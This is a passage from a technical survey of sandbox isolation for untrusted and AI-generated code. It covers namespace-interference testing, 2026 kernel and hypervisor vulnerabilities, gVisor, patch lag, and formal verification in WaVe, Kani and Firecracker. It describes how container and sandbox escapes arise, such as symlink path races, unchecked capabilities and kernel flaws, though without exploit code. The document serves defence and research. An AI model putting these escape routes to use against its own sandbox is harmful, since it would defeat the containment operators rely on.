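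$$W(S) \cap R(Q) \neq \varnothing.$$

This is the opposite of the condition that would rule out storage channels, so KIT focuses its tests on the places where a proof of that condition would fail. It also requires that the receiver's read come from a system call that a namespace should isolate. The researchers had to describe those calls by hand, which took about three hours.

That left 235 million pairs, many of which exercise the same code. KIT groups pairs that share both the kernel instruction that writes and the one that reads, then runs one pair from each group. The 1.13 million tests took ten hours on four servers and exposed all nine bugs the researchers report. A comparison run of 8.66 million randomly chosen pairs exposed only five.

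### Separating interference from chance

Results can also differ simply because time has passed. KIT reruns the receiver from several different starting times and marks the parts of the result that vary as unreliable. For example, the call that describes a file returns timestamps and a size, so KIT can ignore the timestamps and still compare the size.

The tests initially produced 15,353 reports of a difference. Removing unreliable results left 891, and removing reports about resources that no namespace protects left 808. Of these, 679 came from a single bug. Liu and colleagues sorted the 808 reports into 71 groups by the pair of system calls responsible and spent about 30 hours working through them. Sixty-one reports were false alarms, mostly because a resource that looked protected wasn't, and 11 remained undecided.

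All nine bugs were in the networking code of Linux 5.13. The researchers reported seven to the kernel's developers and already knew of discussions about the other two. The paper's text gives the number of confirmed bugs as six, but its table marks seven as confirmed or fixed. The developers had fixed three by publication.

One of the bugs let a container see which low-level network sockets other containers had open by reading the file `/proc/net/ptype`. The kernel function behind the file did not check which namespace a socket belonged to. The developers had already fixed a similar leak in the same function but missed this one. The Python job from earlier sections could have read the file even though its network namespace has no outside connection.

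Another bug concerned flow labels, numbers that IPv6 uses to mark related packets. Linux lets programs use labels without registering them until some program reserves one exclusively, and then it switches to strict checking. This switch applied to all containers, so when one container reserved a label, others that used unregistered labels could no longer connect or send data. No setting in config.json would have prevented this.

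KIT detected five of seven known namespace bugs that people had found by hand. It missed one because it ignored the affected resource, which varied from run to run anyway, and the other because the receiver needed an identifier that the kernel had chosen during the sender's run. KIT also finishes running the sender before it starts the receiver, so it cannot find bugs that need both to run at once. It can't usefully test the time namespace, whose contents always vary.

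### Interference that namespaces don't address

KIT discards any difference that depends on timing. Anjali and Swift (2025) study timing effects in *Locked In, Leaked Out*, measuring how programs in containers, microVMs and full virtual machines slow each other down through kernel data structures and the locks that guard them. If two containers need the same lock, one has to wait for the other, however well their namespaces separate what they can see.

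*OSmosis* (2023) gives a similar example. Containers share the kernel's table of open files, and one container can use it to deny service to the rest. The paper adds that lightweight virtual machines such as Firecracker save memory by leaving some work, including device drivers, to the host. These virtual machines therefore share some state in the host kernel, though much less than containers do.

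The survey *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026) cites an older experiment in which 50 of 88 common exploits worked inside containers with default settings. Capabilities, seccomp filters and access-control modules stopped attackers from gaining privileges more effectively than namespaces did. daytona's `Privileged: true` setting removes most of these stronger barriers but keeps namespaces.

### The kernel flaws of 2026

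The kernel's recent security record is poor. Over the two years to May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 11 published vulnerabilities in the five engines combined and about 3,500 in Linux. The security company Depthfirst counted 5,976 Linux vulnerabilities since the start of 2026, according to Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*. The two Linux counts almost certainly rest on different methods, because even if all 3,500 had appeared in 2026, nearly 2,500 more would have had to follow after May. Public databases also add some vulnerabilities late, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov's figure for May 2025 rose from 28 to 86 in the six weeks between two of their searches.

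Neither number measures how many ways out of a container exist. The kernel's developers have assigned its CVE identifiers since 2024, and they assign one to almost any fix that might matter to security, because they often can't tell whether a bug is exploitable. Many of the fixes are in drivers for hardware that a server doesn't have. A script in a container can exploit a flaw only if the host runs a kernel version with the flaw and has loaded the affected code, the filter permits a system call that reaches that code, and the container has the privileges needed.

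The risk from CVE-2026-72018 depends on these conditions. An AI system built by the security company XBOW found the flaw in networking code that IBM wrote for mainframes and that newer kernels also run on ordinary machines. An attacker needs CAP_NET_ADMIN, the capability to administer networks. The Python job has no capabilities, so its script could not have used the flaw, but the flaw would have been a risk in a privileged container.

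The conditions a flaw requires can also make it seem less dangerous than it is. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel Dirty Frag LPE Exploit Enables Root Access Across Major Distributions* (2026) describes two flaws, called Dirty Frag, that let an ordinary user become root. One requires the ability to create a namespace, which Ubuntu blocks. The other requires a module that Ubuntu loads but Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.1 doesn't include by default. An attacker who has both can use whichever one the machine allows. Attackers were already exploiting a related flaw, Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), in the kernel's cryptography code.

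The GhostLock flaw (CVE-2026-43499) had been in Linux since 2011, according to ITPro's *Cyber researchers sound alarm over a 15-year-old Linux kernel flaw*, and an attacker can exploit it using only the ordinary system calls that programs use to coordinate their threads. Python needs those calls too, so a seccomp filter that blocked them would also stop the job. Nebula Security, which found the flaw, says that its exploit works 97 per cent of the time and can escape from containers. Linux 7.1 includes the fix, but several long-term versions still lacked it in early July.

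A one-character mistake in the kernel can let a container take over the host. Root.cz's *Chyba v nf_tables způsobená jedním vykřičníkem umožňuje získat roota* reports on CVE-2026-23111, a bug in the kernel's packet filter where a misplaced exclamation mark reversed a condition. The developers fixed it on 5 February by changing one line, and a security company published a full account four months later. The delay gave operators time to update, but those who didn't remained exposed.

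A count of kernel flaws in the thousands overstates how many are usable, but an attacker needs only one, and in 2026 researchers published several that attackers could exploit from an unprivileged container. Depthfirst, which sells AI security tools and so benefits from alarm, concludes that containers are no longer a security boundary and recommends microVMs. Even so, the evidence supports that recommendation for hostile code on a shared server.

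microVMs still depend on the host's kernel. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* reports that CVE-2026-99999, a flaw in the host's network code, lets a virtual machine read the host's memory and, according to its discoverer, also change some of it. The flaw is not in KVM. It is in code that handles packets for every guest, and a count of the monitor's system calls would not reveal it. The kernel's developers merged a repair on 14 October, and some distributions had yet to ship it when Cybernews reported the flaw.

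### How gVisor reduces exposure, and the cost

gVisor keeps the script away from most of this code by answering its system calls elsewhere. In its default mode, the host kernel interrupts the script whenever it attempts a system call. A small handler passes the request to the Sentry through shared memory, the Sentry works out the answer, and the script continues. If the script asks for its process number, the Sentry looks it up in a table of its own. If the script asks for data from a file, the Sentry may have to make a request to the host, but it chooses the call and its arguments itself.

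Two kernel flaws, CVE-2024-50264 and CVE-2025-21756, show how gVisor and microVMs limit a script's access to the host kernel. Both flaws are in the code for sockets that connect virtual machines to their hosts. According to Andronchik and Lokhmakov, a container under runc can reach that code directly. A script under gVisor generally can't, because the Sentry doesn't pass on requests for that kind of socket. In a microVM, a script can reach only the guest kernel's copy of the code.

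The Sentry also exposes much less of the machine to the script. It lists 15 entries in `/dev`, compared with 268 in daytona, and reports a made-up kernel version. Two host details still leak, the total memory and the server model name, because gVisor's developers haven't yet replaced the contents of those files with invented ones.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov found three published vulnerabilities in gVisor over two years. None allowed an escape, but two came from weak random numbers in the Sentry's own network code and revealed information about the host. The only published escape dates from 2018, when the Sentry's filter failed to block a call that renames files on the host. gVisor's protection therefore depends on the filter being correct as well as short. A later section describes how to check a filter.

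gVisor's drawbacks include slower execution, because each intercepted call requires extra switching between programs. In the five-product study, 100 runs of the same Python script caused 43 per cent more host system calls under gVisor than under runc. The increase suggests extra work but does not measure delay, since calls differ in length and the study did not time the products.

Some programs have more compatibility problems with gVisor. The Sentry rejects io_uring, which some databases use for fast disk access, and userfaultfd, which lets a program manage its own memory faults. gVisor also ignores any AppArmor profile in config.json without reporting an error, so an operator who relies on one would not know it was missing. This appears to break the OCI rule that a runtime must fail if it can't apply a setting.

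### Patches that don't arrive

Engine developers usually release a fix on the day they announce a flaw. Products that use those engines can take much longer, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that this delay varied far more than anything the engine developers did.

arrakis had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days, during which the developers released 12 newer ones. Two of those repaired serious flaws, including CVE-2026-45782, which could let a guest take control of the host. The self-hosted version of e2b had kept its Firecracker version for 399 days and had lacked the repair for a similar flaw, CVE-2026-5747, for at least 44. Nobody outside the company can tell which version e2b's cloud service runs.

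daytona, the weakest product by design, was up to date. It gets runc from Docker, and Docker's runc 1.3.5 contained the repairs for all three path races of November 2025. An operator who installs runc from Ubuntu 24.04's own archive instead doesn't get the November repairs, because Ubuntu judged them too intrusive to adapt to its older version. The authors had first assumed that daytona worked this way and corrected themselves after reading its installation guide.

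gVisor's developers reverse the usual order. They released repairs for four recent flaws between 165 and 458 days before publishing a CVE number. Operators who always install the newest release benefit from this. Those who wait for a CVE before upgrading stay exposed for months, while the repair is in public source code for attackers to study.

Firecracker has the tightest filter in the study, yet its two vulnerabilities of 2026 both crossed the boundary between guest and host. The study suggests that the bugs were in the part of the kernel that the filter still allows, but its own descriptions place them in Firecracker's programs. One lets a guest write outside a buffer in the monitor's memory. In the other, a symbolic link causes the "jailer", the helper that prepares Firecracker's confined directory, to overwrite a host file. The link flaw violates property 4 in the same way as the path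 flaws in runc and youki, so moving to a microVM doesn't remove the need for a correct setup program.

### What fuzzing reaches

Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to provoke errors. Of the engines in the study, only gVisor is fuzzed publicly and continuously, as the Linux kernel is. Firecracker and libkrun have no public fuzzer, although Amazon, which develops Firecracker, may well run one privately. Andronchik and Lokhmakov leave libkrun out of their ranking by published vulnerabilities because it has none, which is weak evidence of security if nobody has looked for them.

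Cloud Hypervisor's developers have written 18 fuzzing programs, including one for the virtual disk code that contained CVE-2026-45782, but their automated checks compile these programs and never run them. A member of the Qubes OS security team found the flaw by reading the code. Fuzzing might have found it earlier, though none of the five recent flaws in Cloud Hypervisor and gVisor could be traced to a fuzzer. The gVisor sample is biased because a bug that its fuzzer catches early may never receive a CVE number.

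runc has two fuzzing programs, which test how it reads user names and JSON files. The path races needed a second process that changed the filesystem while runc was working, and a fuzzer that feeds text to a parser never creates that situation, however long it runs.

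## WaVe: a WebAssembly runtime with proved file and network isolation

*WaVe* (Johnson, Laufer et al., 2023) presents a WebAssembly runtime that makes operating-system calls on behalf of untrusted programs. Its proof shows that, under stated assumptions, these programs stay within the memory, files and network addresses granted to them. The proof covers every call a hostile program could make, whereas a fuzzer tries only some of them. WaVe does not run Linux containers, but its job is close enough to an OCI runtime's to make it a useful precedent.

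### WebAssembly's memory and its calls to the host

WebAssembly is a portable instruction format. Developers compile C, Rust and other languages to it, and a second compiler translates the result for a particular processor. Each program has a single block of memory, its linear memory, and refers to locations in it by their offset from the start. Offsets are 32-bit numbers, so they cannot exceed 4 gibibytes. Runtimes commonly reserve 8 gibibytes of addresses and block the second half, so that a program that reads or writes past the end of its memory stops at once.

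This confinement depends on the compiler. Fastly's *Prevent Wasm Compiler Bugs Early* describes a bug in Cranelift, which the cloud company used to compile its customers' programs. Cranelift could get the wrong result when adding a distance to the start address, which might have let a program access memory outside its block. Fastly fixed its servers before anyone exploited the bug.

Even with a perfect compiler, memory confinement covers only the program's own reads and writes. To open a file, a WebAssembly program must call a function that the runtime supplies, and the runtime then makes the system call with its own access to the host. If the runtime passes on a bad path, the kernel opens a file the program should not reach, even though the program never accessed memory outside its own. The kernel can also break the memory confinement, because when it reads a file, it writes the contents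 to whatever address the runtime gave it.

The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) standardises these functions, known as host calls. Its designers based it on POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems. *Securing Stack Smashing Protection in WebAssembly Applications* (2024) dates the first main version to late 2020 and the second, which came out after the WaVe paper, to early 2024. A program starts with no access to files, and the application that hosts it gives it access to particular directories. Like the OCI specification, WASI is written in informal English, so each runtime's developers have to work out which checks each call needs.

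Developers sometimes make mistakes in a sandbox's checks. In Wasmer, another WebAssembly runtime, the call that removes a directory checked the program's path and produced a safe version of it, but then gave the kernel the original path. Eight other calls used the safe version. Native Client, an older sandbox for web browsers, checked that a buffer's offset plus its length was within the shared memory, but a large sum could wrap around to a small number and pass the check. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, an offset of 4,294,967,290 plus a length of 10 gives 4.

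### Effects, a policy and a contract for each call

WaVe has three properties to prove:

- Memory isolation: every read and write on the program's behalf falls within its linear memory.
- Filesystem isolation: every file that the program accesses is inside its assigned root directory.
- Network isolation: every socket uses a permitted protocol, and connects only to addresses on a list that the program cannot change.

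A full model of Linux would be enormous, so Johnson and colleagues model only what matters to these properties. They describe each system call using seven kinds of effects. For example, `read` writes up to a given number of bytes at a given address and uses a given open file. The model leaves out the kernel's caches and tables, and it is abstract enough that Linux and macOS can share most of it.

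During verification, WaVe keeps a list of all effects so far, called the trace. The trace exists only in the proof, so it costs nothing when the program runs. Write $\tau$ for the trace before a host call, $\tau'$ for the trace after it, and $\mathrm{allowed}$ for the safety policy. The proof establishes for every host call, with any arguments, that

$$(\forall e \in \tau:\ \mathrm{allowed}(e))\ \Rightarrow\ (\forall e \in \tau':\ \mathrm{allowed}(e)).$$

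The trace is empty when the program starts, so it contains no forbidden effects. By induction, no sequence of host calls can add one, regardless of its length or the arguments a hostile program passes.

For memory, the policy is a set of inequalities. If linear memory starts at $b$ and has length $m$, and a system call reads or writes $n$ bytes from address $a$, then

$$b \le a,\qquad a+n < b+m,\qquad a \le a+n,\qquad b \le b+m.$$

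The last two, which look trivial, are false when a sum wraps around, so they rule out Native Client's mistake. When a system call fills several buffers at once, WaVe adds one effect per buffer and applies the same test to each.

A contract states what must be true before a function runs and what the function guarantees afterwards. Prusti, an automatic verifier for Rust, checks each function against its contract and relies on the contracts of any functions it calls. If Prusti cannot establish a guarantee for every input, the build fails. Developers still have to write strong enough contracts, but they don't have to write the proof steps.

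### A contract for opening a file

The contract for opening a file has three parts, shown here in simplified form. A `requires` condition must hold before a call, and an `ensures` condition must hold afterwards.

```rust
// What the operating system does (trusted)
#[ensures(trace == old(trace) + PathAccessAt(dirfd, path, follows))]
fn openat(dirfd, path, follows) -> Fd;

// What the program may do (trusted)
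fn allowed(PathAccessAt(dirfd, path, follows)) -> bool {
    dirfd == sandbox_root
    && is_relative(path)
    && no_parent_is_a_link(path)
    && (!follows || !is_link(path))
    && depth_never_negative(path)
}

// The host call (verified)
#[requires(all_allowed(trace))]
#[ensures(all_allowed(trace))]
fn path_open(dirfd, path, flags) -> Result<Fd>;
```

Suppose the granted directory, `/srv/jobs/17`, contains a link called `reports` that points to `../../secrets`. The program calls `path_open` with `reports/data.json`. If `path_open` passes this path straight to `openat`, the kernel follows the link and opens `/srv/secrets/data.json`, which is outside the granted directory.

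Prusti rejects that version of `path_open` because it can't prove `no_parent_is_a_link`. The contract must hold for every possible path, so Prusti rejects the code when the developer builds the runtime, before anyone creates the link.

The developer therefore adds a step that replaces each link with its target, which turns the request into `../../secrets/data.json`. The link conditions now hold, but `depth_never_negative` fails. Depth goes up by one for each ordinary name in a path and down by one for each `..`:

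| Part of the path | Depth |
|---|---|
| `..` | −1 |
| `../..` | −2 |
| `../../secrets` | −1 |
| `../../secrets/data.json` | 0 |

The whole path has a depth of 0, so a test of the whole path alone would have accepted it. WaVe's condition covers the shorter parts as well. If the developer makes `path_open` return an error whenever the depth falls below zero, Prusti accepts the function, and a program that tries to use the link gets the error. (A link to an absolute path such as `/etc` would fail `is_relative` instead.)

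Wasmer had a flaw of this kind. According to GitHub's *Symlink bypasses filesystem sandbox* (2024), versions up to 4.3.1 followed a symlink out of the granted directory if the program asked to both create and write to the file.

Replacing links correctly is difficult because Linux's rules depend on the system call, its options, the position of the link and the number of links already followed. WaVe's developers therefore proved only that their code's output contains no link the kernel would follow, not that the code matches all those rules. A bug in the replacement step could open the wrong file inside the root directory but not a file outside it. The proof thus gives part of file confinement (property 1) but does not guarantee that each write goes to the named object (property 4).

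For network access, a new socket must use TCP or UDP over IPv4. This rules out the socket files that the Python job from earlier sections could have used to reach a host program despite its empty network namespace. Each connection must go to an address and port on the list. The proof also shows that no host call changes the list, since a changed list could let a forbidden address pass the check.

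### Size, effort and speed

The paper breaks WaVe's 7,264 lines of code down as follows.

| Part | Lines | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | 4,646 | Verified |
| Proof code | 1,261 | Verified |
| Safety policy | 43 | Trusted |
| Operating-system model | 567 | Trusted |
| Definitions for the verifier | 227 | Trusted |
| Additions to Prusti | 548 | Trusted |

The trusted parts add up to 1,385 lines, slightly more than the paper's stated total of 1,357. The runtime needed about 300 lines of contracts, many of which repeat the condition that a buffer is inside linear memory. A full verification run takes 30 to 60 minutes, according to the WaVe repository on GitHub.

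Johnson and colleagues do not report how much work WaVe took. According to Ecosyste.ms' *WaVe*, the repository dates from April 2021, about two years before publication, but that doesn't show how many people worked on it or how much of their time went into the proof.

WaVe is smaller than a complete production WebAssembly runtime because its developers left out the compiler and proved three safety properties instead of full correctness. Wasmtime, a widely used WebAssembly runtime, and its compiler Cranelift together have about 750,000 lines of code, according to *Constant-Time Wasmtime, for Real This Time* (2023). In *Femto-Containers* (2022), Zandberg, Baccelli and colleagues verified parts of a much simpler runtime for microcontrollers, with a few hundred lines of code. They argued that WebAssembly would require hundreds of thousands of lines and far more proof, which is a reasonable estimate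 for a complete production system.

WaVe was generally faster than Wasmtime at host calls, even though its isolation is proved. On five common host calls, WaVe took on average 2.16 times as long as a direct system call, and Wasmtime took 2.43 times as long. Wasmtime was faster at the two calls that look up a path, `open` and `stat`, because its developers had optimised that step. In a database test with 811,000 host calls, nearly all of them reads and writes, the corresponding ratios were 1.11 for WaVe and 1.59 for Wasmtime.

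These results cover only the time spent in host calls, and the test machine kept its files in memory. The Wasmtime results come from version 0.31.0, which carried extra code for asynchronous calls. Johnson and colleagues describe WaVe's speed as largely incidental, since code simple enough to verify was also easy for the Rust compiler to optimise.

### Testing the model, and what remains trusted

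A mistake in the operating-system model could invalidate the proof, so the researchers fuzzed the model. They generated inputs that met the stated conditions, made the real system calls and compared the results with the model. For calls that write directly to a program's memory, they first blocked access to nearly all other memory, so that a write anywhere unexpected would cause an error. Each fuzzer ran for 24 hours, and none found a mistake in the model.

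They did find one bug in WaVe itself. When a program finished, the runtime did not close the descriptor for its root directory, so the host process could eventually run out of descriptors. Prusti missed the bug because WaVe's method can only express rules that hold before and after every host call, which excludes a rule like "every opened file is eventually closed". This gap matters for OCI runtimes because leaked descriptors caused runc's 2024 escapes.

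A second fuzzer ran the same sequences of calls on WaVe, Wasmtime, Wasmer and WAMR, a runtime for small devices. It found no bugs in WaVe but several in the other runtimes. For example, Wasmer let programs write to files they had opened only for reading. On macOS, Wasmtime could truncate a file when a program asked it to reserve space.

WaVe's trusted computing base includes the kernel, Prusti, the Rust compiler and the code that loads each program. It also includes the compiler that translates the WebAssembly, unless a separate tool checks its output. The proof assumes that each program has only one thread and that its root directory contains no special files such as `/proc/self/mem`, which gives a process access to its own memory.

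For a container runtime, the most serious assumption in WaVe's proof is that no other process changes the root directory. WaVe resolves symbolic links before it opens the file, so another process could change the path between the two steps, as in runc's path races. The proof doesn't rule this out. Wasmtime had already switched to a lookup that the kernel performs as one operation. *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers* (2025) traces Wasmtime's file creation to openat2, which the repaired runc also uses.

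That paper also shows that one WebAssembly program can exhaust the host's disk bandwidth by reading, writing, creating and deleting files without limit. WaVe's policy would permit this because none of its effects measures resource use (property 6).

### Why runc is harder to verify

WaVe stays active for as long as the program runs. The program opens every file through one of 45 WASI host calls, so a proof about those calls covers every file. runc's work ends at execve, so a proof about runc could show that it set up the container correctly, but file confinement afterwards would depend on the kernel. gVisor's Sentry is more like WaVe in this respect because it continues to handle calls while the program runs.

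A similar proof for runc would also need a richer operating-system model. WaVe never creates a namespace, mounts a filesystem or changes its root directory, so a path keeps the same meaning throughout the proof as long as nothing else interferes. runc does all three, and each changes where later paths lead. To capture this, the model would need to represent mounts, root directories and open descriptors as state that each system call updates, rather than only listing effects.

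WaVe also gains from accepting fewer programs. A container can run any Linux binary, but WaVe can run only programs compiled to WebAssembly. The researchers had to leave out some standard benchmarks that needed more than 4 gigabytes of memory or used exceptions, an error-handling method their tools did not support. The Python job would need WebAssembly versions of the interpreter and every compiled library it imports.

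### Verified compilers and the flaws of 2026

WaVe's proof covers only the host calls, so a complete isolation argument also needs assurance about the compiled program. Johnson and colleagues suggest pairing WaVe with VeriWasm, which checks the compiled machine code and rejects any program whose memory accesses it can't confirm as safe. Bosamiya, Lim and Parno (2022) instead built two safe compilers, described in *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly*. vWasm has a machine-checked proof, while rWasm translates WebAssembly into Rust and relies on the Rust compiler's safety checks. Their slides report about two person-years of effort for one compiler and one person-month for the other, and the larger figure is almost certainly vWasm's.

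Researchers have also proved properties of the lowering rules in Cranelift, the compiler that Wasmtime uses in production. These rules replace Cranelift's internal instructions with those of a particular processor. But Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) disclosed a critical flaw in them. The developers had introduced the flaw in version 32 without updating the formal model to match. The verifier flagged it once they updated the model.

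The mistake resembled a path race inside a single program. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-34971*, the compiled code calculated an address twice, checked one result and used the other. The flaw affected only ARM processors and programs with 64-bit memories. *Wasmtime*, an advisory in the Julia programming language's security database, adds that one of Wasmtime's default protections prevented it. The proof was sound but covered an older version of the code. Wasmtime's developers now plan to run the verifier on every change to the rules.

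That flaw was one of 12 that they announced on the same day, three times as many as in all of 2025. The other critical flaw among the 12 was in Winch, Wasmtime's newer compiler. They had found 11 of the 12 in three weeks by having language models search the code and confirm each suspected bug with a working test. *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in October they fixed two more critical flaws in Cranelift, one of which affected only ARM. *Wasmtime Patches Two Critical Sandbox Escapes* (Delgado, 2026) gives each of these two a severity score of 9.9 and lists versions 36.0.19, 48.0.7, 49.0.4 and 50.0.0 as repaired.

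Wasmtime's host calls had flaws in 2026 as well, and WaVe's policy would not have prevented all of them. OSV's *CVE-2026-47261* (2026) describes how a program with read-only access to files could empty a file by opening it with an option that discards its contents. The fix, which GitLab reproduces, adds one line that marks such a request as a write. NVD's *CVE-2026-58494* describes how a program could overwrite read-only files by renaming them or creating a second name for them, because Wasmtime checked permissions on the directories but not on the files.

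WaVe's effect for opening a path records which directory and path the program used, but not whether it wanted to read or write. Both flaws satisfy WaVe's filesystem property because they stay inside the granted directory, but they violate property 1, which pairs each object with a kind of access. A developer could close this gap by adding the kind of access to the effect and a matching condition to the policy.

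A third flaw did let programs leave the granted directory. RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* (2026) gives it a severity score of 8.8. WaVe's property forbids such an escape, but a proof would reveal the flaw only if its model handled trailing slashes as the operating system does.

WaVe remains a research prototype, and Ecosyste.ms shows no code added to its public repository after October 2023. Some of the same researchers went on to verify process isolation in Tock, an operating system for small devices. Rindisbacher's *TickTock* describes the resulting system, which uses a different Rust verifier, Flux, and takes half a minute to check.

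For AI-generated code, a narrower interface may be more practical than all of WASI. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) presents TOOLPRO, which compiles a language model's Rust program to WebAssembly and runs it in Wasmtime with no access to files or the network. The program can reach the outside only through a single host call, which specifies a service, its arguments and whether the request reads or writes. A verifier would then check one host call instead of 45, although each service behind it would still need its own rules.

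## Proofs about virtual machine boundaries: Firecracker, SeKVM and the Nitro Isolation Engine

A microVM also narrows the interface between a script and the host, and it runs ordinary Linux programs without recompiling them to WebAssembly. When an engine calls Kata Containers to create a container, Kata starts a virtual machine, and a helper program inside the virtual machine builds the container with the guest kernel's namespaces. A script that escapes the container must still escape the virtual machine to reach the host. Developers have applied formal methods to several virtual machine monitors and hypervisors, with results ranging from checks on a few functions to proofs that one virtual machine cannot read another's memory.

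### Firecracker's device queues

Amazon wrote Firecracker in Rust and built it on KVM, the Linux kernel's hypervisor. AWS says Firecracker starts a microVM in about 150 milliseconds and runs customers' code in Lambda and Fargate. Each Firecracker process runs a single microVM. According to a post on the Kani project's blog (Kani, 2022), one thread in that process takes management requests, another emulates a network card, a disk and a socket device, and each virtual processor has its own thread.

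The guest uses these devices through VirtIO, a standard for virtual hardware. It shares some memory with Firecracker and writes a table of requests there. Each entry in the table gives the address and length of a buffer and, if a request needs several buffers, the number of the next entry. A hostile guest can write anything in the table, such as an entry number outside it or a chain of entries that never ends, so Firecracker has to handle every possible table safely.

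Kani, AWS's bounded model checker for Rust, can check claims of this kind. The developer writes a harness, which looks like a unit test but calls `kani::any()` where a test would use a particular value. Kani then checks all values at once. This illustrative harness tests a function that follows a chain through a table of four entries:

```rust
const N: usize = 4;

fn chain_length(next: &[usize; N], last: &[bool; N],
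                head: usize) -> Option<usize> {
    let mut i = head;
    let mut seen = 0;
    while seen < N {
        if i >= N { return None; }        // outside the table
        seen += 1;
        if last[i] { return Some(seen); }
        i = next[i];
    }
    None                                  // no end within N entries
}

#[kani::proof]
#[kani::unwind(5)]
fn chain_is_safe() {
    let next: [usize; N] = kani::any();   // written by the guest
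    let last: [bool; N] = kani::any();    // written by the guest
    let head: usize = kani::any();        // written by the guest
    if let Some(n) = chain_length(&next, &last, head) {
        assert!(n >= 1 && n <= N);
    }
}
```

On a 64-bit machine, the guest controls five 64-bit numbers and four true-or-false values, which gives $2^{324}$ combinations. Kani searches for one that breaks the assertion. It also checks every array access by default. If the developer deleted the line that tests `i >= N`, Kani would report an out-of-bounds access and could supply a table that causes it.

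The loop runs at most four times, and the bound is 5 to allow for the final test of its condition. If the developer set the bound too low, Kani would report that the loop might continue past it instead of reporting a successful proof. For a table of 256 entries, the bound would have to be 257.

The harness also assumes that the table stays the same while the function reads it, but a guest with two virtual processors can change an entry in the meantime, much as an attacker swaps a link in a path race. Kani doesn't model threads, but the developer can approximate these changes by making every read of guest memory return a fresh arbitrary value. The function above would pass that stricter check because it copies each entry number into `i` and tests the copy before using it.

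AWS's real harness also fills guest memory with arbitrary contents (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026, *Kani*). It checks Firecracker's queues against a clause of the VirtIO standard. Kani found that a guest could crash Firecracker during start-up by placing part of a queue in an address range reserved for devices. The crash would have stopped only the guest that caused it, because each microVM has its own process.

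A harness can also pass without checking anything. Developers may restrict the inputs with `kani::assume`, and if no input meets the restriction, every assertion holds trivially. One harness shown at FOSDEM, an open-source conference, tests when a VirtIO queue in rust-vmm, a collection of Rust components for virtual machine monitors, must notify the guest. It guards against this problem with a statement that makes Kani report whether any input reaches the important branch.

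### The rate limiter, and what Kani leaves out

Firecracker limits how fast each guest can use its disk and network, which is a small part of property 6, the bound on resource use. The limiter keeps a bucket of tokens that refills over time, and each operation removes some. The developers wanted to show that a guest can't exceed its configured bandwidth in any one-second interval. Whether a guest can exceed it depends on exactly when the limiter reads the clock, which a tester can't control.

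For the proof, the developers replaced the clock with a function returning arbitrary times that never go backwards. Kani then found several bugs. The worst was a rounding error that, with the right timing, let a guest exceed its limit by up to 0.01 per cent. A guest limited to 100 megabytes a second could have gained 10 kilobytes a second, which hardly matters in practice, but ordinary tests and fuzzing had both missed the error.

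The limiter also uses Euclid's algorithm to simplify a ratio. For 64-bit numbers the algorithm's loop runs at most 93 times, so a bound of 94 covers every input, but Kani still hadn't finished that check after an hour. Delmas and colleagues then added a loop invariant stating that each pass preserves the set of common divisors. Kani needs to examine only two passes to confirm an invariant, and this check took 0.54 seconds. It proves less than the slower check would have, because the solver could not derive from the invariant that the result divides both inputs. The function's contract therefore guarantees only that the result is greater than zero.

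Delmas and colleagues say Kani found eleven bugs that testing and fuzzing had missed in four Rust projects. In their list, they report that fuzzing missed three of them. For the other eight they mention only tests, and a fuzzer independently found one of those in under a minute. The most convincing comparison comes from s2n-quic, Amazon's implementation of the QUIC network protocol, where a fuzzer ran almost 16.8 million inputs without a failure and Kani found the bug in 20 seconds. The bug appeared only near the point where a number's encoding grows from one byte to two.

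The project's developers reported in Kani (2023) that Firecracker had 27 harnesses after seven months of joint work, all of which ran on every code change in about 15 minutes. By 2026 there were 34, and a run took 21 minutes. Most of Firecracker has no harness. Neither of Firecracker's two 2026 vulnerabilities is on the list of bugs Kani found, although one let a guest write outside a buffer, an error Kani looks for in any code it checks.

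Kani also can't analyze what happens inside system calls. Where Firecracker makes one, the developer must supply a substitute, and the proof assumes that the substitute behaves like the original. Firecracker runs its guests through system calls to the KVM hypervisor, so the harnesses don't cover KVM, the processor or timing leaks.

### The Rust standard library

Firecracker and youki both rely on Rust's standard library, where about 7,500 functions are marked `unsafe`, meaning that the programmer must check requirements the compiler can't. About 3,000 more use such code internally. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, by Cook, Delmas and colleagues, describes a public campaign that began in November 2024 and pays contributors for proofs. The campaign aims to show that the library is free of undefined behaviour, meaning errors such as reading outside a buffer, after which a program may do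 anything.

Contributors wrote 725 Kani harnesses by hand in fifteen months. They nearly stopped adding new contracts around October 2025, so AWS built Autoharness, which generates a harness for each function whose inputs Kani can construct by itself.

| Stage | Functions or harnesses |
|---|---|
| Functions in the library | 33,955 |
| Skipped by Autoharness | 17,207 |
| Harnesses generated | 16,748 |
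| Generated harnesses that passed | 11,970 |
| Functions proved against a written contract, by hand or automatically | 989 |

The campaign generates over 16,000 harnesses, and 4,778 of them fail because of timeouts, unsupported features or missing models of other code. Delmas and colleagues give the number generated as the number verified on each code change. The harnesses that pass cover 35 per cent of the library's functions. Fewer than 3 per cent of functions have a proof against a contract, which Cook and colleagues consider the strongest result. They treat 622 passing `unsafe` functions as candidates for further review, because a pass may mean only that Kani doesn't check the requirement that makes the function unsafe.

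The campaign found no new memory-safety vulnerability. Contributors did find that some vector-arithmetic functions returned wrong results, but they found this by random testing, not by proof. Cook and colleagues take the absence of vulnerabilities as evidence that Rust's existing tests work well. This is plausible for the functions covered so far, but nobody has yet submitted an accepted proof for the types that threads use to share data.

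None of this would have prevented youki's path flaws, which involved no undefined behaviour.

### SeKVM: a small core inside KVM

Firecracker depends on KVM, which is integrated with Linux and has more than two million lines of code. The usual benchmark for kernel verification is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers needed about ten person-years to verify 9,000 lines. At that rate, verifying KVM would take more than 2,000 person-years.

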